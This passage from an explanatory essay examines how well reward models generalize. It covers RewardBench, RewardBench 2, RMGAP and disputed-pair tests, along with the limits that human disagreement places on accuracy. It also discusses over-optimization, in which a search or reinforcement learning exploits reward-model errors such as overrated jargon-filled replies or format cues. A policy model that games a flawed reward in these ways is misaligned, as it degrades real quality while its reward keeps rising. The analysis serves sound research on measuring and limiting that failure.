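These experiments show that a small model can imitate another reward model on new prompts from the same dataset, but not how well it would predict people's choices or how accurate it would be on an unfamiliar subject. Theory adds little assurance. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a neural network on a fixed embedding eventually learns the correct probabilities, but their bound on its error shrinks extremely slowly as comparisons are added. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, with the theorem's two smoothness constants set to 1 and 2, halving the bound's main term takes 2^513 times as many comparisons.

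Tests with human choices have covered narrower tasks. In the food-donation project, models fitted separately to each person correctly predicted an average of 83% of that person's answers about new pairs.

### Unfamiliar prompts

The most widely used test of chatbot reward models has been RewardBench, in which a model picks the better of two replies. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that the best scores were close to the maximum by 2026. It also reports that in the test's math problems, the better answer often puts the final result in a box and the worse one does not, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the format.

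*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

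Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The drop probably reflects both unfamiliar prompts and the change from two replies per prompt to four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would find the best of four replies only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster on the same prompts, which makes the effect of the format smaller.

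Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for models the researchers had trained themselves. This suggests that those developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

The highest score the paper reports on the new benchmark is 84.1%, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

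*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four replies in clearly different styles, then wrote a version of the question to suit each reply. For example, one version of a question about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, which calls for a formal, terse reply. Another asks for an explanation to use at a safety workshop for teenagers, which calls for a casual, wordy one.

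With this design, knowing which replies are good in general gives a model no advantage. A model that always ranked the four replies in the same order would get exactly half of the pairs right and find the best reply a quarter of the time. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested got 70% of the pairs right, and none found the best reply more than 49.3% of the time. Models wrote all the prompts and replies, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the material by hand, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark.

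A third test looks for cases on which reward models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, collected replies to 1,000 prompts, which they had rewritten in case the reward models had seen the originals. For every two of ten reward models, they selected the ten pairs of replies on which the models' scores differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, decided which reply was better. Four models appear in all three studies:

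| Reward model | Best of four, RewardBench 2 | Best of four, RMGAP | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 46.6% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 49.2% | 37.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 44.1% |

The first two columns use almost the same format, so different odds of guessing correctly can't explain the gap of about 30 points or more between them. But RMGAP tests a different skill as well as using different prompts. Nobody has measured the effect of unfamiliarity alone, which would require testing the same kind of judgment on both familiar and new material.

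The percentages in the last column must average close to 50% across the ten models, because when two models disagree about a pair, usually one agrees with the judge and the other doesn't. The top model on RewardBench 2 came last of the ten, with 24.9%. This means that it disagreed with the judge on about three quarters of its disputed pairs, not that it would get three quarters of ordinary pairs wrong. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed pairs, although it had scored only 75.8% on RewardBench 2. The judge's own preferences may have influenced these results, since no person checked whether those preferences matched human ones.

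### Why searching for a high reward is the hardest case

Luo and colleagues looked at extreme scores, and so does anyone who uses a reward model to pick the best of many replies. A reply can score highest because it is very good or because the model greatly overrates it. The more replies there are, the more likely the model is to greatly overrate at least one of them.

This example compares two fictional reward models. The true rewards of ordinary replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A adds an independent error of the same size to every reply's reward, and it orders 75% of random pairs correctly. Model B scores 99% of replies perfectly. The other 1% contain some trick, such as a stream of impressive jargon, and Model B gives them a score of 5 although their true reward is −3. It orders 98% of random pairs correctly.

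| Number of replies to choose from | Model A's score for its choice | True reward of A's choice | Model B's score for its choice | True reward of B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.98 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 4.99 | −2.96 |

With ten replies, the two models do equally well on average. With 500, Model A overrates its choice by an average of more than 2 points but still picks a good reply, while Model B almost always picks a trick reply. Model B's scores keep rising as its choices get worse, and a test on random pairs would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy there is near-perfect. The quality of the choice depends on whether the errors are larger among the replies that the search favors, and the search favors those replies because of the errors.

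In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, known as over-optimization, in language models. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people, and its labels trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized replies against a small model and checked them with the gold one. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized and the original distribution of replies. The gain in gold reward was close to

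d(α − βd) for choosing the best of N replies, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, and the first peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed greater gains before the decline. Choosing the best of N replies moves the distribution slowly, since the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N at most. Going from 10 replies to 500 increases d only from about 1.2 to 2.3. Reinforcement learning can go much further.

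Liu, Shi and Sun note that the usual protection is a penalty for straying from the starting model. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, this penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It limited the damage but didn't raise the gold reward that the language model could reach at a given distance from the starting model. Another protection is to average several reward models, because they are less likely to make the same errors. In 2025, Sun and colleagues averaged ten small models on frozen embeddings and reported replicating the earlier finding that averaging reduces over-optimization. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models have learned from the same data.

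Newer work shows that the effect of optimization depends on how developers do it. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average result across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. However, choosing from only 16 replies is a mild form of optimization.

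For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was a much poorer guide. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training, and reward models with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 all raised it to around 60. But results dropped sharply if the reward model was built from a different language model than the one being trained, or if its comparisons covered different prompts from those used in the training, so some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped. In both cases, the training probably produced replies unlike those the reward model had learned to judge, which is the coverage problem again.

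Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the language model from each training run, so their experiment would not have detected a late decline in quality like the one Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. To pick the best version, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward. Without one, the developer would keep training after quality peaks, because the reward continues to rise.

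### What accuracy means when people disagree

All these percentages rest on the assumption that one reply in each pair is the right choice. When people disagree, Halpern and colleagues treat each answer as a sample from the population, in which some share prefers the first reply. If that share is 55%, a model that picks the first reply agrees with the majority but predicts only 55% of individual answers, the highest accuracy possible for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

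How often people agree with each other limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time. That puts the limit at 84% if the majority was the same size on every pair, but at only 73% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors who had supplied training data, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors who had not. The models may therefore have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. The small drop for new contractors is encouraging, but the company selected both groups by the same process, so the drop may be larger for other people.

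Benchmarks mostly avoid questions whose right answer depends on a preference the user hasn't stated. Malik and colleagues chose questions with verifiable answers because preferences are subjective, and they were cautious about safety questions on which users might disagree. A score of 84% on their benchmark is therefore not comparable with 72% on the contractors' answers. Zhou and Li include the preference in the prompt, so that each prompt has one right answer. That is a reasonable test for users who say what they want, but the grieving user in the opening example didn't say whether a reply should mention faith.

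Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a prediction is. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one reply to another, and that one model predicts 60% and another predicts 95%. Both pick the majority's choice, so both count as correct. But the first model's average logistic loss on people's answers is 0.67, and the second's is 1.23. With a β of 1 in the earlier training formula, training with the first model multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by 1.5, and training with the second multiplies them by 19.

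Train's test of the BART forecast avoided this problem by comparing predicted shares with actual ones. The model correctly predicted only 68% of individual choices even in the sample used to fit it, but it could still have correctly predicted how many people would take the train. The same test would work for a reward model if many people judged each new pair. RewardBench 2, RMGAP and the study of disputed pairs have only one verdict per comparison, so they can't show whether a reward model represents a divided population correctly or whether it contradicts a preference that everyone shares.
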